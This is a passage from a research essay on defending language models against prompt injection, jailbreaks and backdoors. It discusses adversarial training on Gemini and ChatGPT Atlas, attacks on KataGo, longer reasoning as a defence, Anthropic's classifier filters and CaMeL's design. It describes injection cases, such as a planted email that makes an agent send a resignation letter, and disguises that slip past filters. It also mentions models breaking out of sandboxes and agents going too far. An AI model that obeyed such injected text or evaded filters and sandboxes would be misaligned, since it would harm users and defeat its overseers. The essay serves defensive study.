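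The case closest to Christiano's main worry is a backdoor, which makes a model behave well until a trigger appears. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model designed to turn harmful when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training could make that backdoor stronger. If the attacker never finds the trigger, training doesn't penalise the behaviour behind it, and may only teach the model to distinguish the trigger more precisely. Attacks on internal states don't require knowing the trigger, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that using them made backdoor removal more effective. But researchers had planted those backdoors and had at least a vague description of the bad behaviour, which a developer looking for an unknown goal would lack.

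### Gemini and the calendar

Google DeepMind gave one of the most detailed accounts of adversarial training in a commercial model. Shi and colleagues describe tests in which a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to an attacker. The attacker can't see the rest of the conversation, so the same hidden text has to work across many different conversations. Creating a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

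To train Gemini 2.5, the team generated thousands of successful attacks. It got a good response to each by adding a warning about private information to the prompt, then kept the responses in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. Further training used reinforcement learning. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so that the team could test whether the protection would carry over to it. The attackers then started over against the new model.

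| Function | How the attack is built | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | A tree of attempts, keeping the most promising (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | One model writes and another criticises | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Random tokens, kept if they help | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in training) | A tree of attempts, keeping the most promising (TAP) | 100% | 94.6% |
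| Calendar (not in training) | One model writes and another criticises | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (not in training) | Random tokens, kept if they help | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89 to 42 percent, with no noticeable loss of general ability. Protection against random tokens carried over completely to the calendar function. Protection against TAP, which writes ordinary sentences, hardly carried over. TAP needed only half as many queries to find its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 as on Gemini 2.0, so the training had not made that attack harder to find.

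The model appeared much more robust against old attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, with functions that were also absent from the training data, the attack success rate fell from 92 to 18 percent. Shi and colleagues say that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested it only on these prompts.

They suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability offset some of the benefit of training, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from FAR.AI, found that larger models became clearly more robust when trained on attacks, but improved little without such training. This is mildly encouraging for the injury classifier, which was tiny by current standards, because a larger model might learn more from the same training.

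### An attacker that learns

OpenAI has gone further in automating the attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects an agent that operates a web browser for its user. A language model acting as the attacker proposes an injection and tries it in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The model revises the injection several times before settling on a final version, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for attacks that work. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses first.

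The attacker learnt to lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human red teamers had missed. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against this attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still worked. In December 2025 it announced that every Atlas user had the new version. This training follows two of Christiano's suggestions, since the attacker has inside information about the model and much more computation than a person could apply. But OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update, and it strengthened other safeguards at the same time.

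Both companies work on attacks whose success a program can check. In Google's tests, a program could check whether the model had called the right function with the passport number in it, so the training loop could run through thousands of attacks without a human judge. No such check exists for an overseer that gives subtly dishonest advice. Christiano was counting on amplification to recognise such failures, and none of these experiments tests whether it can.

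### How much of the gain comes from training

Adversarial training has produced no guarantee of security, but it can make attacks less successful. Nasr and colleagues tested three training-based defences and broke each one at least 96 percent of the time, and Shi and colleagues consider it impossible to list every attack that a model should train on. Still, training lowered most of the attack success rates in Google's tests, even when the attackers adapted. GPT-6 Astra also resisted conversational attackers that OpenAI had not used in training better than its predecessor did.

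Attacks have recently become more difficult, but it is harder to say how much of this is due to training. The UK's AI Security Institute measured the rising time needed for a biological jailbreak by comparing whole systems, so filters may account for much of the difference. Google's report contains a rare comparison of training with an outside defence, a warning against revealing private information that was placed after the untrusted text. The table shows how often TAP succeeded on the calendar task.

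| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, trained on attacks | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The warning stopped far more attacks than the training did, although the training still stopped about two fifths of the attacks that got past the warning. The two models differ in more than their exposure to attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. It also covers only the attack on which training did worst. The warning has problems too, since users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, and stronger attackers have since broken other defences that rely on prompt wording.

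For jailbreaks that seek dangerous help, the evidence favours filters over training. OpenAI's best universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 got past the model's training with little loss of the model's skill, and only the strengthened safeguards stopped it completely. OpenAI had picked that jailbreak because it worked well on the model, so the result makes training look weaker than it would against a typical attack.

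The evidence on prompt injection is more mixed. Extra safeguards cut the success rate of repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in computer tasks by only about a quarter. The much lower rates for later Claude models on other tests may therefore be due more to changes in the models, including training on attacks, than to the software around them. Developers could settle this by reporting how often adaptive attacks succeed with and without the outer safeguards, for the same model before and after adversarial training.

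## Search and longer reasoning as a defence

Developers can also give a model more computation for each answer, so that it can check its first judgement before acting on it. Amplification relies on the same idea. Go programs have combined extra computation with repeated training for years, so they can show what Christiano's loop does for security in practice.

### AlphaGo Zero as a working model

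In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano called DeepMind's Go program a proof of concept for his strategy. The program learns two functions of the board position s. The first, p(s), predicts the move the program will eventually choose, and the second, v(s), predicts who will win if the program plays both sides. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, in which p suggests moves to explore and v evaluates the resulting positions. Then p is trained to predict the move the search chose, and v to predict the winner.

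The pair (p, v) plays the part of the model X in the loop, the search is the amplification step, and the training is distillation. A better p makes the search stronger, which gives p a better target to imitate. If the process settles, it does so where

X ≈ Distill(Amplify(X)),

so that the search no longer finds improvements that training can pass on.

Christiano thought this procedure had a safety advantage because it needs only a way to improve a model's decisions while keeping it aligned, not a reward that captures what people want. He didn't think tree search would be suitable outside games, because a search aimed at a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He had more hope for letting a well-meaning model "think longer".

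Go should be a favourable case for security. In the discussion of the post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general, because every game eventually has a winner. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### The attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which is trained much like AlphaGo Zero. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started from random play and learnt from games against fixed copies of KataGo, using KataGo's network to predict their replies.

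Training the first attacker took only 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then attacked the repaired program and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture.

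Training the second attacker took just under 14 percent of KataGo's training computation. The table shows how it did against KataGo without the passing rule. The attacker used 600 search steps per move throughout.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games played | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

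KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search steps per move. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. This 2,400-fold increase in search reduced the attacker's win rate by only about a quarter. The win rate at ten million steps is imprecise because it was measured over 50 games, but even at the low end of the plausible range, about 58 percent, the attacker would still win most games.

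The attacker is weak at Go and loses to amateurs. It also did poorly against other programs, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. People have used its strategy much more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that when the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, Shin had a two-stone head start. The versions of KataGo differ, but the contrast shows that playing strength is a poor guide to resistance to this attack. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

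### Why more search helps so little

Tree search looks at many future positions, but it asks the same network to judge them. In simplified form, after visiting N positions s₁ to s_N, it estimates the value of a move as

Q = (1/N) Σ v(sᵢ).

If v overrates all these positions by 0.3, Q is also too high by 0.3, whether N is a thousand or ten million. The search corrects the mistake only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, such as one where the ring has already been captured. Voting is limited in the same way when the voters share an error.

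In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the problem, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained why training doesn't remove the weakness. Rings rarely appear when KataGo plays itself, so the network has too little data to learn how to judge them. There are also a vast number of ring positions, which differ in the size of the ring, the stones inside it and the space around it. What the network learns about ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well enough to make up for the missing data.

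Both players in a practice game have the same blind spot, so neither exploits it, and the mistake isn't corrected by losing games. Repeated amplification and distillation can therefore settle on a very strong player with a serious flaw.

Search helps with some weaknesses. It easily fixes one that Wu described as a blind spot of only two or three moves, because the bad outcome is within the search's reach. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents of nearly equal strength in a digital card game were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The paper attributes the difference to search, but it tested each agent this way only once.

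### Three attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but with more training it learnt a variation that won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 steps of search.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo with this training and tried two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo for nine more rounds, each against an attacker adapted to the previous version. In the other, they trained a new program using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design. They then trained new attackers against each program.

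| Program | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo after a year of practice with rings | 65% at 4,096 steps, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| The same version, attacked through the short blind spot | 91% at 512 steps | 6% |
| KataGo after 1.4 years of practice with rings | 75% at 4,096 steps, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 59% at 4,096 steps, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
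| The same version, against a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 steps, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| The transformer program | 78% at 65,536 steps | 467% |

Measured the same way, the original attack took 10 percent of KataGo's training computation, somewhat less than Wang and colleagues had estimated. The transformer's figure is so high because that program had little training, so it is a poor guide to how much computation an attack needs. The result does show that a different network design doesn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose the weakness.

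The repairs worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against earlier attackers. More search also made it harder to attack, cutting the separately trained attacker's win rate from 81 to 4 percent. But the hardened program lost 66 percent of its games against the original KataGo, which suggests it had become somewhat weaker at ordinary play. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

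All but one of the attacks in the table were versions of the ring, and an amateur could defend against any of them almost every time. The resources used to train the attackers are also upper limits on what is needed, because someone may find a more efficient method. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the problems Go programs still struggle with.

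### What Go leaves untested

Every call to a Go program's network takes the whole board as input, including all the stones the attacker has placed. Go programs have no equivalent of the low-bandwidth overseer, which reads only inputs from a fixed set. Attacks on them therefore test whether amplifying a model's capability also makes it secure, but not whether hiding most of the input from each call would.

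The ring is also the kind of weakness Christiano expected to survive, because it comes from the learning process. A program that loses to it is still playing to win, so in his terms the loss shows incompetence, which he never hoped to eliminate, rather than a failure to cooperate. The attacks are evidence against a looser hope that enough rounds of improvement will remove serious weaknesses without anyone looking for them.

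Splitting the problem might help here. A ring is in danger when few empty points remain next to its stones, and people can count those points one stone at a time. A group of agents that each saw a small part of the board could in principle do the same, provided one of them asked about the ring. Tseng and colleagues didn't try this.

### Language models that think longer

In his 2017 post, Christiano also suggested amplifying a model by calling it many times to update a workspace, so that it can think longer about a problem. Reasoning models similarly write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can ask for more or less of this reasoning.

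In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while under attack. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage written by the attacker. The attacker wanted the model to give a particular wrong answer, such as the correct one plus 1.

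One attack filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, and another used a language model that revised its attempt after each failure, up to 25 times. Longer attacks worked better, but for an attack of any length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same was true in most settings for injections hidden in web pages. But when the attacker wanted the model to give the right answer multiplied by seven, the success rate rose with a little more reasoning before it fell, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions.

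Forty human red teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

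Human attackers needed roughly twice as many attempts per success at the highest level as at the lowest. By the rough conversion used for the injury classifier, this adds about one bit to the complexity of the simplest attack. The gain is useful for a method that needs no extra training, but attacks still succeeded far more often than in the arithmetic tests, where success rates were near zero. The human attackers could choose any wording, and they tried to make the model break real content policies, which are less precise than the rules of arithmetic.

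### Attacks that more reasoning did not stop

Reasoning helped least when the rule was unclear. Zaremba and colleagues let an attacking model reword requests for harmful information, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. It often removed the signs of bad intent and asked for general information that could also serve a harmful purpose. The automated scorer counted the answers as harmful, though OpenAI's policies might have allowed them. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its policies to the law, since more time can make a judge more careful but doesn't settle what an ambiguous law means.

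Attackers with access to a model's internals could also succeed by replacing the tokens in their passage with arbitrary internal values, which an algorithm chose to produce the wrong answer. With no limit on the size of these values, a few of them brought the attack's success rate close to 100 percent. Ordinary users can't do this, but the result shows that long reasoning doesn't protect a model from every possible input.

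Two other weaknesses come from the reasoning itself. A "think less" attack gets the model to cut its reasoning short, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning can also be a problem. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, and Zaremba and colleagues suggest that an attacker could cause this deliberately, which they call "nerd sniping". More reasoning therefore helps on average, but an attacker can look for cases where it doesn't.

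### Later tests

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) reports similar benefits when models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, are made to reason for longer. Cisco's comparison of Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning, described earlier, suggests a similar benefit in long conversations.

But Wu and Xiang also found that more reasoning consistently made models less robust if the attacker could see the intermediate steps. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write something harmful before it reaches a safe answer. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves this, because a model that uses tools while it reasons may take a harmful step before it finishes, and attackers have ways of extracting hidden reasoning. An amplified overseer would face a similar problem if its agents could act outside the group before others had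 checked their work.

The gain from extra computation also depends on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that read both images and text against attackers with full access to them. One model, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers trained its image-reading part to resist attacks. After that, longer reasoning added significant protection. This resembles the pattern in Go, where search helps if the network correctly judges at least some of the positions the search reaches. Christiano's hope for thinking longer similarly depended on the model already being close enough to aligned at the start.

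## Small classifiers placed around a large model

A model that reasons for longer still makes the final decision itself, so an attack that misleads it gets through. Developers therefore also put separate classifiers around the model. Each classifier checks for one thing, such as a user seeking help with a chemical weapon, and can block an answer even after a jailbreak has worked on the model. Of the defences that have made attacks harder, this one most resembles Christiano's hope for many overseers with narrow jobs.

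Ordinary code can answer the question if it is narrow enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that compared every response with a list of known secrets before the user saw it. No secret leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. A prompt can't change how the filter compares text, and developers have to list only the secrets, not every way of asking for them. But this works only when they can list in advance what must be kept secret. Recognising instructions for a weapon takes judgement, so developers train models to do it, and attackers can try to fool those models.

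### How developers train the filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules permit explaining school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Other programs translate and rephrase them or combine them with known jailbreak techniques, and a language model generates further attacks. The classifiers learn from these labelled examples and from a set of harmless conversations. If a new threat appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples without retraining the main model.

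An input classifier reads the user's request. An output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If t₁ to t_k are the tokens so far and y = 1 means harmful, it estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k)

and stops the answer when this passes a threshold. It can't wait for the end, because the user sees each word as it appears.

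A linear probe reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained probes of the form

p = σ(w · ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations at the current token, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. During training they averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token wouldn't raise an alarm. A probe costs almost nothing to run because the main model has already computed the activations. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5,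 one of Anthropic's smaller models.

### The 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. No report matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five questions.

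The prototype was impractical, however, because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and its classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. Anthropic then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons alone, with a much longer list of permitted subjects. In automated tests, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to below 5 percent. They raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

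These two sets of results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the one that refused nearly half of its users, while the practical one was tested only against an automated collection of attacks. The collection included some new jailbreaks and some attacks designed to defeat classifiers, but it couldn't adapt to the system as a person would.

### The 2026 successor

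Further red-teaming of a practical version found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material so the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to answer in coded language that the output classifier couldn't identify as harmful without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it.

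This required more compute, so the researchers next put a smaller classifier in front, which passed only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final design, a probe watches every exchange and passes on about 5.5 percent of them. A separate classifier then examines those, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

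| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

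Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours, and nobody got answers to all eight questions. Against the separate classifiers, red teamers had found four jailbreaks that got all eight answers, after an average of 27 hours.

The reduction in computing is much better established than the gain in security. If the final design had been no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. Nobody in the bounty programme fully broke the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

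Attacks that got past the filters often made the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the disguises to graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. An attacker has to hide the request from the classifier while leaving it clear enough for the main model to answer well. One disguise reduced accuracy less than the other, which suggests that attackers may find others that reduce it even less.

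The cost of filtering depends on the model. If the separate classifiers still added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model, as they did in 2025, the final design would add less than 1 percent. But Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that classifiers accounted for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models.

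### What a second filter is worth

Security engineers have long recommended several layers of defence, but "nobody says what a layer is worth", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. Suppose that two filters miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks, that either can block a request, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. An attack gets past both with probability

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

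If two filters each miss 5 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25 percent. If they miss the same attacks, they still miss 5 percent together. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises the combined miss rate to 0.7 percent, nearly three times the independent figure, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6 percent. Language models often make the same errors when they vote, so developers can't assume that filters built from similar models will fail independently.

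False alarms add up in the meantime. If each filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests, two independent filters block about 2 percent.

Developers can instead block a request only when both filters flag it, which reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests. mbgsec (2026), a security blog, quotes Anthropic's figures for one such system, which checks a coding agent's actions. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone too far. A slower check then reviewed the flagged actions. This cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent, because an action could go ahead if either filter approved it. In Cunningham and colleagues' design, the probe's score still counts after the second classifier runs, so the second stage has less power to overrule a correct alarm.

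Filters that use different information may make fewer of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. In the 2025 study, the input classifier reduced the success rate of a sample of the red teamers' prompts from 14 to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed. We can't tell how much the two classifiers' errors overlapped without knowing how well the output classifier performed alone on the full sample.

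Correlations measured on old attacks may also mislead, because an attacker can look for inputs on which every layer fails. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of weak defences in image recognition. Two combined parts chosen to work together, and the third combined three unrelated defences. An adaptive attacker beat all three with small changes to the images. The 0.25 percent in the example is a reasonable estimate for attacks designed without the filters in mind, but not for an attacker who can search for inputs that get past every filter.

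### Two layers around a browser agent

The best published result for layered filters comes from Anthropic's auto mode, a set of safeguards for agents that use tools. According to Anthropic, a probe scans web pages, files and other material before the agent reads them. If something looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to distrust the material and keep to the user's request. A classifier then checks each action the agent proposes and can block it. The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it isn't especially small.

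For the release of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested the agent in 129 browser scenarios against professional red teamers, who had ten attempts at each scenario. The table gives the results with extended reasoning on.

| Model | Successful attempts without the layers | Scenarios broken without them | Successful attempts with both layers | Scenarios broken with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
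| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |

The strongest evidence for the layers comes from the more vulnerable models, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. About 790 attempts succeeded against the two models combined without the layers, and one succeeded with them. The Opus 5 results are weaker evidence because only about 48 attempts succeeded without the layers, which left few to stop.

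Anthropic argues that the layers fail independently because one checks incoming material and the other checks outgoing actions. That is plausible, but the test didn't measure each layer separately. In coding tests with the probes alone, the gains were smaller. The number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attacks succeeded fell from 13 to 4 out of 40 for Opus 5, but rose from 8 to 11 for Mythos 5. In tests where the agent operated a computer through its screen, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 scenarios both with and without the probes. The check on actions may therefore account for much of the gain in the browser, although the tasks and attacks differed.

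The quality of a layer matters as much as the number of layers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, an automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a browser 8 percent of the time. The original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 percent, and improved ones to 1.4 percent. Anthropic said at the time that even a 1 percent success rate was a meaningful risk.

Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that attackers have defeated layered defences, including auto mode in a few small trials in August 2026.

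### When release depends on the filters

Some models are now sold to the public only because they have filters around them. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. It instead released Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards. Fable 5 was one of the two models on FAR.AI's leaderboard in which no universal jailbreak was found, but when a model is this capable, even a few attacks that get past its filters can matter a great deal.

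False alarms also have a commercial cost, because the filters block a wide range of legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk security work such as penetration testing. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests, so users get weaker answers rather than none. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. Organisations that need the full abilities can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has lighter safeguards.

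On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Amodei also delayed the start of training for the next model by six weeks, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him calling the delays costly. The decision suggests that Anthropic didn't consider its filters good enough for the models it was about to release, even though the filters had become cheaper and harder to beat. A more capable model can do more harm with each attack that gets through, so filters have to improve as models do to keep the risk from rising.

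### Narrow questions, whole inputs

Developers improve these filters by collecting new attacks and training on them, whereas Christiano's loop builds each round's overseers from the previous round's. Anthropic did use one step that resembles distillation when it trained an experimental probe on a larger classifier's scores, but it didn't use that probe to build a better classifier for training the next probe. So nothing in the method multiplies the difficulty of an attack from one round to the next.

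The filters' inputs are also broad, even though their questions are narrow. An exchange classifier reads the whole conversation, including everything the attacker wrote, whereas meta-execution would show each agent only a small part. Anthropic gave its classifier more context, the opposite of Christiano's approach, because a classifier that saw only the answer was easier to fool. Similarly, a genuine quotation misled the judges in Ought's film-review experiment when they saw it without its context.

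Hiding some text from the classifier can still help. According to mbgsec, Anthropic's auto mode removes the agent's own explanations before the classifier judges an action. Otherwise, an agent that has read an injection might persuade the classifier to allow what the attacker wants, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it.

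## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

Anthropic's auto mode hides an agent's explanations from the classifier, but the agent still reads web pages that may contain injections. A stricter design never shows such text to the model that chooses the actions. It gives that model only a name for the text, much as an agent in meta-execution can pass on a pointer without reading the text it points to.

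### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, for example to send email. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools, and Willison assumed that an attacker might take control of it at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between the two models.

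Suppose the user requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have $VAR1 summarized. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends an instruction to display $VAR2. The user sees the summary, but the privileged model receives only the variable names in place of the email and its summary.

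Willison made one exception, allowing the quarantined model to send back a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list. He called the whole solution "pretty bad", since it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

### One request through CaMeL

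Two years later, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this pattern and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) goes through their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes.

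Under the two-model pattern, the quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model can't see the address, so it carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL handles the request as follows.

1. The privileged model reads the user's words and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
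2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the extraction step, the quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address in a required format.
3. The interpreter stores the address in a variable with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from untrusted text inherits its labels, so the address is as untrusted as the notes.
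4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a rule written in code. For example, the rule for sending email might require a trusted recipient. If the address fails the check, the interpreter can refuse to send the document or ask the user to approve it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the main guarantee, which they call control-flow integrity. Let u be the user's request, e the trusted descriptions of the available tools, and d the untrusted data. The privileged model writes a plan

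π = Plan(u, e),

and d has no part in it. When the interpreter runs π, d can affect which of the plan's branches it follows and what values the actions contain, but it can't add an action that the plan doesn't include. CaMeL also guarantees that no action breaks the rules, provided that the labels are correct.

Neither guarantee ensures that the extracted values are true. They also don't protect against a malicious user or harmful text that an honest user pastes into the request. Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and users who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything.

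The software also has to implement the design correctly. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's normal mode lost the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value, so untrusted data could get past the rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe another flaw, in which a variable can keep a trusted label even though untrusted data determined its value.

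### Labelled variables and pointers

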